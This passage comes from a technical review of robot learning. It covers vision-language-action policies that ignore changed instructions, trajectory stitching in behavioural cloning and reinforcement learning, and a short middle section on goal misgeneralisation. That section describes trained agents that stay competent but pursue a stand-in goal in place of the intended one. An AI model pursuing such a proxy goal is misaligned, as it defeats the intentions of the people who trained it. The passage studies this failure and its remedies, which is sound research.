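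On more varied recordings from real robots, the model without instructions had a prediction error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the model with them. The error without instructions was more than 50% higher, which suggests that the instructions did carry information in these recordings, although Lian and colleagues call the two results comparable.

Fang and colleagues took models trained with instructions and removed the text only at test time. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of LIBERO episodes, π₀.₅ in 51.7% and π₀ in 18.5%. π₀ may rely more on language than the others, or an empty instruction may disrupt its behaviour more.

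### LIBERO-PRO

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is an influential test of whether LIBERO scores reflect memorisation. It changes the objects' appearance, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, and the surroundings. In one example, a policy told to put salad dressing in a basket picked up a can of soup that had replaced the dressing. When nothing was there, the gripper closed on air. The policy also followed nearly the same path when the instruction was "xxx". This last result is weaker evidence that the policy ignores its goal, because "xxx" has no correct response and the scene's usual task is a sensible guess.

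Policies fail when objects are moved for the same reason they fail when instructions change. If the salad dressing is in the same place in every demonstration, the policy can match the demonstrations by memorising its location, without learning to look for it.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites. The first three rows and the last come from *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026), which combines the benchmark's public leaderboard with results for its own model. Other recent policies include PatchWAM, from *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), and the models in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) and *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026). The reasoning model comes from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026). A dash marks a score missing from these comparisons.

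| Model | Appearance | Position | Wording | Task | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 68 |
| π₀ | 91 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 39 |
| π₀.₅ | 96 | 21 | 96 | 1 | 53 |
| PatchWAM | 81 | 9 | 97 | 5 | – |
| HABILIS Brain 0 | 72 | 18 | 93 | 21 | – |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | – | 42 | – | 48 | – |
| Reasoning model | 60 | 58 | 73 | 57 | – |
| RageVLA | 72 | 59 | 93 | 52 | 86 |

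OpenVLA and π₀ failed completely when objects changed places, while π₀.₅ succeeded 21% of the time on average and 38% in the goal suite. When a single object was shifted, success fell to zero beyond about 14 centimetres for OpenVLA and π₀, and beyond about 28 centimetres for π₀.₅. Zhou and colleagues credit π₀.₅'s larger architecture and more varied training data, but the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

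As with LIBERO-Plus, the overall average hides most of this, because a policy that replays its training movements can still succeed when only the appearance or wording changes. OpenVLA averages 52% over all the tests but solves none that move objects or change the task. The reasoning model scores much better on those two changes but worse on appearance and wording.

The scores in the task column may not measure how well a policy follows instructions. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. A typical test program would therefore give the policy the old instruction but score it on the new task, so a policy that followed its instruction perfectly would fail. They could not establish which instruction each model on the leaderboard had received. They cite an independent re-test of π₀.₅ from an online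 discussion, which they did not repeat, in which the model scored 4% with the old instruction and 26% with the new one. On that evidence, the 1% in the table greatly understates how well π₀.₅ follows instructions, though 26% is still poor.

### Changing only the instruction

Cleaner tests keep the scene fixed and give the robot a different task that is possible there. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 such tasks for LIBERO scenes. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed only the object to pick up, in ten simulated scenes and six real ones. Both groups recorded whether the robot did the new task or the scene's original one. GR00T N1.7 is a VLA model, and FastWAM learned to predict video as well as actions.

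| Test | Model | Completed the new task (%) | Completed the original task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, simulation | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| | π₀ | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| | π₀.₅ | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues, simulation | π₀.₅ | 11.5 | 69.5 |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| | FastWAM | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| | LingBot-VA | 1.3 | 84.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues, real robot | π₀.₅ | 5.8 | 74.2 |
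| | GR00T N1.7 | 3.3 | 90.8 |

These robots usually completed a task, but the wrong one. LingBot-VA, which handled disturbances during execution best on average, almost never followed the new instruction.

Some parts of an instruction affect a policy's behaviour more than others. For *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) wrote 59 new tasks for LIBERO scenes. The policy π₀.₅ succeeded in 21.4% of attempts at these tasks, compared with 93.8% on the original tasks. When the instruction named a different object, success was 29.3%, ranging from 0% to 80% across tasks. When it named a different destination, the policy failed in all 260 attempts.

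The instruction does affect these models, so "ignoring" is not quite accurate. Jiang and colleagues found that replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence cut π₀.₅'s success on the object suite from 98.2% to 64.9%. They also trained a simple classifier that could identify the newly named object from the model's internal activity with high accuracy, even though the arm went to the old one. The model encodes the object's name but rarely uses it to choose what to pick up. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a similarly uneven response in π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7, which reacted little to rephrasing or to the names of absent objects but strongly to directional words and empty instructions.

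Driving models also have this problem. *Language2Drive* (2026) proposes the same cause, since each recorded road scene comes with only one expert route, but notes that measuring how much this matters would require controlled training comparisons.

### Making the instruction matter

The mutual-information argument is a reason to record several tasks in each scene. *Correcting Where, Preserving How* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect support in a comparison of existing methods on 16 altered LIBERO tasks. One method, APT, succeeded in 195 of 800 attempts, and 187 of those successes came in the scene that the training data pair with ten instructions.

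Direct tests have been less encouraging. Hou and Zhao fine-tuned π₀.₅ on one new task and raised its success from 3.75% to 90%, but a policy can learn a single task without using the instruction. When they trained on one original task and five new ones, success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28% over 50 attempts. If the five share a scene, a policy that always performed the same task would score 20%, so this is weak evidence that the model used the instruction. Adding the other original LIBERO tasks to the training data cut success on the new tasks to 4%. The experiments updated only a small set of added weights on one graphics card, so they may understate what fuller training could do.

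Lian and colleagues changed the training objective instead. Their model learns to predict actions both from the image alone and from the image with the instruction, and an extra term rewards actions that carry information about the instruction beyond what the image reveals. On SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark whose scenes look different from the training data, success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. The gain is substantial, but the benchmark measures ordinary success rather than the response to a changed instruction. *LA4VLA* (2026) goes further and proposes pretraining on instructions and actions without images, which removes the shortcut during that stage.

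Fang and colleagues correct the action while the robot is running. Let a_img be the action predicted from the image alone and a_full the action predicted from the image and the instruction. The robot carries out

a = a_img + ω(a_full − a_img)

where a weight ω above 1 exaggerates the effect of the instruction. Suppose that the image alone suggests moving 3 centimetres left and the instruction changes this to 2. With ω = 4, the robot moves 1 centimetre right. If the instruction makes no difference to the prediction, no value of ω can help. With a separately trained image-only policy, the method raised π₀.₅'s success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit on their altered tasks, from 39.0% to 41.4%, while success on unaltered tasks fell from 94.0% to 81.4%.

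A policy can also come to depend on irrelevant surroundings. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated two-armed robot to pass a red cube from one hand to the other while six other cubes lay nearby. Removing those six cubes, which should make the task easier, caused a drastic drop in success. To remedy this, they trained the policy with randomly chosen parts of the image features switched off, then tested which selection worked best and kept it. This performed about as well as training in randomised surroundings, without the extra demonstrations. The method changes only which image features the policy uses, and would not by itself make the policy use its instruction.

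### RageVLA and its tests for memorisation

Singh and Kanjilal changed both the training data and the policy's input to address the problem. They cut each LIBERO demonstration into segments, such as approaching or grasping an object, and recorded the gripper's path relative to that object. They could then put the object anywhere on the table, turn it, and move the path with it. They replayed each new trajectory in a simulator and discarded the failures, which left 132,610 for training. They also moved tasks to other rooms and tables, and wrote 20 paraphrases of every instruction.

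RageVLA's policy receives a list of the objects in view with their estimated positions, along with compact encodings of the camera images and the instruction. The whole system has 0.21 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for π₀.₅. Increasing its size to 0.27 billion raised the overall LIBERO-PRO score only from 72% to 73%.

Singh and Kanjilal tested whether the policy used the listed positions or replayed memorised movements. They gave each object in the list another object's position and left the camera images correct. In the original layouts, where replaying would work best, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. Success in those layouts stayed at 96.5% when they removed the list, so the policy could also work from the images. When the objects were in swapped places, removing the list cut success from 96.5% to 69%.

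They also moved the target object by measured distances, with 200 attempts at each distance. The results table gives success rates in percent, first for shifts along one side of the tabletop and then for shifts along the other.

| Shift | π₀.₅ | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 96.5 |
| 7 cm | 91.0 / 92.0 | 98.0 / 99.5 |
| 14 cm | 59.5 / 61.0 | 88.0 / 94.0 |
| 21 cm | 39.5 / 18.5 | 90.5 / 83.5 |
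| 28 cm | 10.5 / 7.0 | 86.5 / 49.5 |

Some of the failures at 28 centimetres in the second direction were unavoidable, because the basket had been moved off the table in one of the ten test files.

The results are good evidence that RageVLA acts on where objects are, but it is less clear whether it follows instructions. When the task changed, it succeeded 96% of the time in the object suite but only 20% in the goal suite, slightly below the 22% for π₀.₅ in the re-test with correct instructions. The comparison of shifts also gives RageVLA an advantage, because it trained on rearranged scenes while π₀.₅ trained on the originals. Singh and Kanjilal did not measure the effects of the new data and the object list separately. They tested only in simulation, and the detector recognises only LIBERO's objects.

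### ReGuide and correcting where the robot acts

ReGuide, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, leaves the policy's weights alone. It starts from the idea that success at each stage of a task requires two things:

Pr(success) = Pr(reaches the right object) × Pr(success, given that it does)

If a robot reaches the right object in 20% of attempts and completes the task in 90% of those, its overall success rate is 18%. Making it always reach the right object could raise that rate to 90%.

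A separate module locates the object that the instruction names. ReGuide uses the policy's planned actions to predict where the gripper is heading. If it is heading for the wrong object, ReGuide takes over and moves the gripper close to the right one, in a pose like those from which the demonstrators grasped. ReGuide then discards the old plan and lets the policy continue, but keeps the policy's movements within limits taken from the demonstrations. Once the robot holds the object, ReGuide handles the destination similarly.

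On the 16 altered tasks, which changed the object, the destination or the scene, ReGuide raised the success rate of π₀.₅ from 39.0% to 94.5%, OpenVLA-OFT from 14.0% to 70.8% and GR00T N1.7 from 13.0% to 69.1%. These results relied on exact object positions from the simulator. With positions estimated from camera images, π₀.₅ reached 87.5%. On a real arm, success with new combinations and unfamiliar objects rose from 15 to 90 out of 100 attempts.

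Much of ReGuide's success still depended on the policy's own actions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced those actions after the first handover with a simple command to descend and close the gripper, success fell from 94.5% to 38.1%. The policy had kept its skills, and its main fault was applying them in the wrong place. But ReGuide does not teach the policy to follow instructions, since a separate module reads them. It also depends on rules written for grasping and placing (or pushing, in some real-robot tests), and might be hard to extend to a task such as folding a towel.

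### Goal misgeneralisation

Reinforcement learning researchers had earlier described a related failure, *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something that only coincided with its goal in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave the only reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

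When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. They also made the end wall passable to test whether the agent had learned to reach the wall or simply to move right. The agent went through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it reached it.

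Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, described an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, a partner often showed it the order. When they substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed it and was repeatedly penalised, although it could observe the penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they turned its camera image upside down, the agent got stuck, which they class as a loss of capability. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra training, but achieves another instead.

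*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains when this can happen. Suppose the stand-in and the true goal call for different behaviour in a share α of training levels. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops within ε of the best average reward, an agent that always pursues the stand-in can count as fully trained whenever α ≤ ε. The reasoning resembles the earlier case of the rare second task, in which the goal was worth only 0.08 bits.

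Their remedy keeps selecting the levels where the agent's reward falls furthest below the best possible. In small simulated mazes, this made agents more likely to pursue the true goal, though not always. The method needs a simulator that can produce such levels and a reward that is correct in them. A counterpart for imitation would be to collect new demonstrations where the policy picks the wrong task, much as DAgger collects corrections in states where the policy makes mistakes.

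The stand-in goal that an agent learns is hard to guess in advance. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects that had not appeared together. A single score for each object predicted which one the agent chose more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs, so the preferences were largely consistent. Shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line or a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

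### Telling the two failures apart

A policy ignores its goal when its actions do not depend on the goal input g, whereas goal misgeneralisation concerns what the policy's behaviour achieves. The CoinRun agent could not ignore its goal in this sense, because it received no goal as an input. A robot that always fetches the mug, wherever the mug is and whatever the instruction, would show both failures.

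Changing only the instruction tests whether a policy uses it. Fang, Jiang and their colleagues found that the instruction seldom determines which task the robot does, but their results don't show whether the robot is pursuing the usual object or repeating a familiar movement. To tell which, an experimenter has to move the object or block the usual route. A robot pursuing the object would follow it or find a way round, while one repeating a movement would still reach for the old place.

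By this test, OpenVLA and π₀ look more like policies that repeat movements, because they failed whenever objects changed places. π₀.₅ is harder to classify, because it still reached its target in about 60% of attempts after a shift of 14 centimetres. When Fang and colleagues removed the usual object from the scene, average success on the newly instructed tasks rose from 20% to 40%, which also suggests that the usual object attracts these policies. The most informative experiment would change the instruction and move the usual object in the same episode. LIBERO-PRO does not do this, because its combined tests exclude changes of task.

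Researchers can also check whether the robot was capable of carrying out the instruction. Zhang and colleagues moved the gripper of π₀.₅ to a suitable position near the right object and then gave no more help. Successful grasps rose from 64.5% to 95.8%, so many of the earlier failures were not due to a lack of skill. With ReGuide's help, π₀.₅ also succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts with a moka pot, but OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7 each succeeded in only 2, so those two models did lack the skill for that task.

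The diagnosis affects the choice of remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that measures that usually improve generalisation can be useless or harmful when an agent has the wrong goal, because they make it better at pursuing that goal. More practice at grasping might help with the moka pot, but it would only make a robot that fetches the wrong object do so more reliably.

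## Joining parts of different demonstrations to reach a new goal

A policy that acts on its goal can still fail at stitching. For example, it may fail to move a mug from table to cupboard when some demonstrations go from table to counter and others from counter to cupboard, but none go all the way. The data contain every movement the robot needs, so researchers have looked for the cause in the learning algorithm, the choice of training pairs, the size of the network and the way it encodes goals.

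### Five states and two demonstrators

Ghugare and colleagues reduce the problem to five states and two actions, up and right. One demonstrator starts in state 2 and goes up through state 3 to state 5. The other starts in state 1 and goes right through state 3 to state 4. The test is to get from state 2 to state 4, which takes one move up and one move right. Hindsight relabelling turns the two trajectories into six training examples:

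| State | Goal | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | up |
| 2 | 5 | up |
| 3 | 5 | up |
| 1 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 4 | right |
| 3 | 4 | right |

No row pairs state 2 with goal 4. The rules "in state 2, go up" and "when the goal is 4, go right" fit the table equally well, so the cloning loss is the same for both, but only the first is correct for the missing pair.

Ghugare and colleagues ran this kind of test on a Decision Transformer, a policy that chooses actions from the goal and the recent history. In a similar five-state problem, three of ten training runs produced a policy that reached the goal. Those three policies ignored the goal in the start state, and the seven that failed ignored the state whenever the goal was 4. When they changed the data so that the correct first action depended on the goal, all ten runs failed. A policy can therefore pass a stitching test by ignoring its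 goal, the same behaviour that causes failures when the instruction changes.

### Combinatorial generalisation

To define the problem for any set of demonstrators, let β_h(a | s) be the policy of demonstrator h, and let p(h | s) be the probability that a recorded visit to state s came from that demonstrator. Pooling the data and ignoring who recorded what gives a blended policy:

β(a | s) = Σ_h β_h(a | s) p(h | s)

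In state 3 of the example, β goes up half the time and right half the time. Overall, β visits each state as often as the demonstrators do, but it connects different pairs of states. A demonstrator follows one route for a whole trajectory, whereas β in effect picks a new demonstrator at every step. It therefore reaches state 4 from state 2 half the time.

Let f^π(s, g) be the success rate of a goal-conditioned policy π from start s to goal g. Ghugare and colleagues define *combinatorial generalisation* as a difference between two averages:

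E₍ₛ,g₎∼β [ f^π(s, g) ] − E_h E₍ₛ,g₎∼β_h [ f^π(s, g) ]

The first average takes starts and later goals from trajectories of the blended policy, and the second takes them from trajectories of single demonstrators. The measure is therefore success on pairs that the demonstrators could connect by combining their behaviour, minus success on pairs that a single demonstrator connected. This is the generalisation gap with its sign reversed, so a policy that stitches well scores close to zero and one that doesn't scores below zero. The first average also includes familiar pairs, such as state 2 with goal 5, so the measure somewhat understates failures to stitch. The experiments tested only unseen pairs.

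As with the mugs, even unlimited data from the same demonstrators would not pair state 2 with state 4 as its goal, because the demonstrator who starts in state 2 never turns right at state 3. Under the blended policy β, this pair is common. If each further step ahead is 0.9 times as likely as the one before to be chosen as the goal, state 4 makes up 0.9²/2, or about 40%, of the goals paired with state 2.

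In simulated mazes, training a Decision Transformer on 10 million recorded steps, ten times the usual amount, made little difference to its success on unseen pairs. Adding layers had no effect. More *varied* data would help, since a demonstrator who occasionally turned right at state 3 would provide the pair directly.

### How value passes through a shared state

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a family of reinforcement learning methods, can solve the example without any new data. It learns a value Q(s, a, g), which is high when action a in state s leads quickly to goal g. After a recorded step from s to s′, it updates the estimate:

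Q(s, a, g) ← r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, g)

Here r is 1 if the step reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and the discount γ makes distant goals worth less. No value is added after the agent arrives. With goal 4 and γ = 0.9, learning takes two steps:

1. The second demonstrator's move from state 3 to state 4 reaches the goal, so Q(3, right, 4) = 1.
2. The first demonstrator's move from state 2 to state 3 reaches a state whose best action is now worth 1, so Q(2, up, 4) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

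The second update uses one recorded step and the current estimate for state 3, regardless of which trajectory that estimate came from. Value has now passed backwards from state 4 to 3 to 2, even though no demonstration followed that whole route. Behavioural cloning has no corresponding step. Its target in each example is the recorded action, so nothing the policy learns in state 3 changes the target in state 2.

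An agent can learn values and still fail to join demonstrations. Monte Carlo methods estimate each value from what happened later in the same trajectory. With a separate table entry for each state and goal, they would leave Q(2, up, 4) at zero, because the first demonstrator never reached state 4. But TD learning trains estimates on other estimates, so errors spread backwards along with the value. This can make training unstable, particularly when the agent cannot collect new data to correct a mistake.

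### Temporal goal augmentation

Ghugare and colleagues give cloning the missing pairs by changing the goals in its training examples. Their method, *temporal goal augmentation*, works as follows:

1. Before training, sort all recorded states into clusters of nearby states.
2. Draw an ordinary training example (s, a, g), with the goal g from later in the same trajectory.
3. With probability 0.5, pick a random state w from the same cluster as g. This waypoint may belong to another trajectory.
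4. Pick a state g̃ from later in the trajectory that contains w.
5. Train the policy to take action a in state s when the goal is g̃.

In the five-state problem, the example (2, up, 3) has state 3 as its goal. The second demonstrator also visited state 3 and then went on to state 4, so the method can change the goal to state 4 and produce (2, up, 4). The method adds about five lines to a cloning program and needs no value estimates.

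The tests covered ten environments and two kinds of policy, a Decision Transformer and a simpler fully connected network called RvS. In the six mazes where the policy received coordinates, augmentation helped each policy in five. In the four tasks with images, it helped RvS in all four and the Decision Transformer in three. One image task required collecting two keys, after training on demonstrations from people who had each collected only one.

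Ghugare and colleagues report an improvement of up to a factor of 2.5. In *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025) give figures for three of the mazes that imply much larger gains. RvS rose from 17% to 97% in a small U-shaped maze, from 1% to 55% in a medium one and from 3% to 38% in a large one. The method works, but less well in larger mazes. One reason may be that each augmented goal joins only two trajectories, while a large maze can require several joins.

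Step 1 also needs a distance between states, but states that are close are not always reachable from each other. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall have similar coordinates, and a mug beside a closed cupboard door is close to one just inside it. If such states share a cluster, the policy learns that an action leads to a goal when it leads to the wall. Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, observed something like this in the medium maze, where a policy trained with augmentation often took routes that crossed walls. Straight-line distance between images worked surprisingly well for Ghugare and colleagues, but their image mazes showed the agent from above. It may be less reliable in a robot's camera view, where a change in lighting could alter more pixels than moving the mug.

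### Test pairs that were already in the data

Earlier work had reported good stitching by supervised methods, often on mazes designed to test it in D4RL, a widely used 2020 collection of recorded data. Ghugare and colleagues found that most start and goal pairs in the tests already occurred together in the training data, because the starts and goals in both came from similar regions, so a policy could score well without joining parts of different recordings.

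A policy could also learn to choose a direction from the agent's location and ignore the goal, because in the recordings the direction often depended mostly on location. In the top corridor of the smallest maze, for example, the agent always moved right.

The replacement datasets confine each demonstrator to a region that overlaps only slightly with the others, and vary the starts and goals so that the agent travels both ways along a corridor. Both policies struggled on these datasets without augmentation. The old D4RL maze scores are still useful for comparing how well methods learn from recordings, but they are poor evidence that a method can stitch demonstrations together.

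### Stitching without temporal-difference learning

The join is easy in the five-state example because both trajectories pass through the same state. A robot arm almost never returns to exactly the same joint angles with the mug in the same place. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, therefore distinguish two cases. In *exact stitching*, one trajectory runs from s to a waypoint w and another from w to g. In *generalised stitching*, one trajectory runs from s to w′ and another from a different state w″ to g. No single waypoint connects the start to the goal, so the network has to generalise across the difference between w′ and w″.

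In a grid world built for one study, an agent picks up boxes and puts them on targets. The agents learn by reinforcement from 500 million steps of their own experience, not from demonstrations. They can explore states that a demonstrator would never visit, so the results apply to imitation only indirectly.

- *Quarters* tests exact stitching. In training, the agent moves boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter. In the test, it has to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter.
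- *Few-to-Many* tests generalised stitching. In training, some boxes are already on their targets. In the test, none are.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues also distinguish *closed* evaluations, which the agent can solve without leaving the states covered in training, from *open* ones, where ordinary solutions tend to leave those states. Few-to-Many is closed, but Quarters becomes open with several boxes, because an agent that carries one box to the far quarter while the rest stay behind creates an arrangement it has probably never seen.

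The number of unfamiliar arrangements grows quickly with the number of boxes. On the 6 × 6 grid, a single box has 36 possible positions, and training covers all of them. Four boxes have 58,905 arrangements, and an agent that always kept them within its two training quarters would see 11,736, about 20%. A failure on an open test may therefore come from unfamiliar states, as described earlier under compounding error, rather than from an inability to stitch.

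In Quarters, a deep Q-network, which learns by TD, was nearly perfect with one box in both training and the test. Its test success fell as the number of boxes increased, reaching 0% with four. Two Monte Carlo agents had a large generalisation gap even with one box. TD learning helped with exact stitching, but it was not enough when the agent had to move several objects.

Few-to-Many gave a different result. On a 5 × 5 grid, a Monte Carlo agent trained with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to tell a trajectory's later states from random ones, could place four boxes after training that required moving only three. In a version with three boxes, where training required moving two, four of the five agents had fairly small gaps. The exception was a Monte Carlo version of the deep Q-network, and Bortkiewicz and colleagues blame its poor exploration. The gap widened for all three methods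 they compared when training required moving fewer boxes.

Enlarging the value network from two layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024 narrowed the gap for both TD and Monte Carlo agents. Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that network size matters more for stitching than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo. However, they tested size only in Few-to-Many, the closed task, so a larger network might still fail with four boxes in Quarters. The Decision Transformer, by contrast, did not improve with more layers. The results probably differ because the transformer imitated a fixed set of trajectories, while these agents estimated values from their own exploration.

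### From nearby goals to distant ones

If an agent can join two short routes, it might join the result to another and so reach goals at any distance. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this is possible. They call a policy *planning invariant* if it takes the same action for a distant goal as for a suitable waypoint on the way:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w), where w = PLAN(s, g)

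If the best route for moving a mug from the table to the cupboard passes the front of the counter, an agent should make the same first movement whether its goal is "in the cupboard" or "at the front of the counter". *Horizon generalisation* means that a policy that acts optimally for all pairs of states closer than some distance c also acts optimally for all pairs.

Planning invariance leads to horizon generalisation by repeated doubling. Suppose a policy is optimal for every goal within distance c, and its current goal is nearly 2c away. Some waypoint on the best route is within c of both the start and the goal. A planning-invariant policy takes the same action for the goal as it would for the waypoint, and that action is optimal because the waypoint is within c. The same reasoning applies at each later state, so the policy is optimal up to 2c. Repeating the argument extends this to 4c,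 then 8c.

The proof measures distance with a *quasimetric*, which satisfies the triangle inequality d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g) but allows distance to depend on direction, as when dropping a mug is quicker than lifting it. The proof also assumes that the policy handles nearby goals from every state, including every possible waypoint. This assumption matters because a policy that acts at random is perfectly planning invariant, since it treats all goals alike, but is bad at near goals and worse at far ones.

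Real policies lose some success each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach write η for the fraction of success a policy keeps at each doubling. They define its *reach* as its success rate summed over all distances, in units of the longest distance at which it always succeeds. In the worst case, the reach is 1 + η/(1 − 2η) when η is below 0.5, and infinite when η is 0.5 or more. At η = 0.1 it is 1.125, only slightly above the value of 1 for a policy that doesn't generalise.

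A policy with infinite reach can still be unreliable. If it always succeeds at 10 steps and has η = 0.8, it would succeed about a third of the time at 320 steps, which is five doublings away (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With η = 0.5, it would succeed about 3% of the time.

In a simple navigation task, agents that used straight-line distance between learned encodings had an η of about 0.5. An agent whose network enforced the triangle inequality had an η of about 0.8 and was the most planning invariant of the trained agents. For a simulated four-legged robot trained on goals up to 10 metres away, no method kept all its success at greater distances. In a winding maze and with a simulated humanoid, a network that enforced the triangle inequality also kept more of its success than a standard network.

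Bortkiewicz and colleagues found the opposite with their boxes, where the same kind of network learned more slowly and had a wider gap. They suspect that allowing distances to differ by direction complicated the network needlessly, because every move in their grid can be undone just as easily. The triangle inequality may therefore help only when the rest of the network's design suits the task.

### Teaching cloning which states lie on the same route

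These ideas suggest a way to improve behavioural cloning without estimating values. If the network encodes a goal similarly to a waypoint that leads to it, a policy that can reach the waypoint should at least take the right first steps towards the goal.

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Representation Alignment*, add a loss that encourages such encodings. One part of the network encodes the current state as φ(s), and another encodes a goal as ψ(g). In one direction, the added loss for a state s and a later state s⁺ from the same trajectory is

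−log [ exp(φ(s) · ψ(s⁺)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(s) · ψ(sⱼ)) ]

where the sum covers s⁺ and states taken from other examples in the batch. Training raises the similarity between a state and its own future, and lowers its similarity to the others. If one trajectory leads to w and another leads from w to g, then ψ(w) and ψ(g) both move towards φ(w), and so towards each other. A similar loss aligns instructions with images of their results. The policy trains by ordinary cloning on these encodings, and needs no planner when it runs.

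On a real robot arm, this improved performance by more than 40% across 13 tasks in four tabletop scenes. Each task was new as a whole, but its steps resembled something in the training data. When told to put the spoons on the towels, the robot succeeded every time, compared with 20% of the time for ordinary cloning from language. It took an item out of a drawer in 60% of attempts, while cloning always failed. Most of the task scores have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the overall pattern is more convincing than the result on any one task.

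The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Myers, Zheng and colleagues prove a limit on how much the average squared error in the actions can grow as tasks get longer. For tasks twice as long, the limit allows an increase of 0.25. Each component of an action lies between 0 and 1, so a policy that always chose 0.5 would never have an error above 0.25. For tasks at least twice as long, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing better than this constant policy. The theorem also assumes that the policy already acts through waypoints.

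Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, point out that contrastive training pushes apart the encodings of two states that never share a trajectory, even when a route connects them, because such states can appear together only as a mismatched pair. Their own loss, BYOL-γ, uses no mismatched pairs. The network uses the encoding of the current state to predict the encoding of a state k steps later in the same trajectory, where k is chosen at random and smaller values are more likely. The cloning loss helps prevent the trivial solution of encoding every state identically.

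They compared these losses on OGBench, a set of simulated tasks with recordings made to test stitching. In its mazes, each recorded trajectory covers at most four cells, but the tests require longer paths. The table gives success rates in percent, and its last column is for a loss that learns its encodings by TD learning.

| Task | Plain cloning | Temporal alignment | BYOL-γ | TD-based loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
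| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 45 | 54 | 58 | 64 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 3 | 11 | 19 | 23 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 29 | 45 | 51 | 42 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 6 | 5 | 13 | 11 |
| Four-legged robot moving a ball | 24 | 14 | 25 | 22 |
| Average of three tasks with images | 34 | 28 | 37 | 31 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 26 | 27 | 35 | 32 |

BYOL-γ does about as well as the TD-based loss without deriving estimates from its own estimates. The gains over plain cloning are modest and nearly vanish with images. They may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers tried four weights for each added loss and reported the best one for every task. In a still larger maze, where the longest journeys join about eight trajectories, none of the methods reached the most distant goals.

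### Asking for the best achievable value

In *Q-conditioned maximisation*, Lei and colleagues keep supervised training but give the policy another input, an estimate Q of how likely an action is to lead to the goal. During training, the policy π(a | s, g, Q) receives the estimate for the recorded action. They also train a second output to predict the highest Q in the data for each state and goal, using a loss that penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. When the agent runs, it predicts this maximum and feeds it to the policy to get an action that achieves it.

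In this version of the five-state problem, moving up leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and moving right with probability 0, so asking for 1/2 selects the correct action. But it is unclear how the method would learn the value 1/2. The model that estimates Q trains on goals from the same trajectory, and the missing pair has probability zero in those data. Any stitching must come from the network's tendency to give similar states similar values, as with the Monte Carlo agents in Few-to-Many.

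That tendency helps a fair amount in practice. The method did better than temporal goal augmentation in all three of Ghugare and colleagues' point mazes. On six D4RL mazes, a version that conditions on reward scored 316 out of 600, compared with 126 for a Decision Transformer and 432 for IQL, a TD method. The D4RL comparison is weaker evidence about stitching, because most of D4RL's test pairs occur in its training data. *QHyer* (2026) uses the same kind of conditioning with a different model for estimating Q.

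### Generating the missing routes and goals

A generative model can produce the connecting route itself. Luo and colleagues train a diffusion model, CompDiffuser, on short pieces of trajectory. To plan a route to a distant goal, the model starts with several overlapping pieces of random noise and refines them together. It conditions each piece on its neighbours and fixes the two end pieces to the start and the goal. A separate network turns the resulting route into actions.

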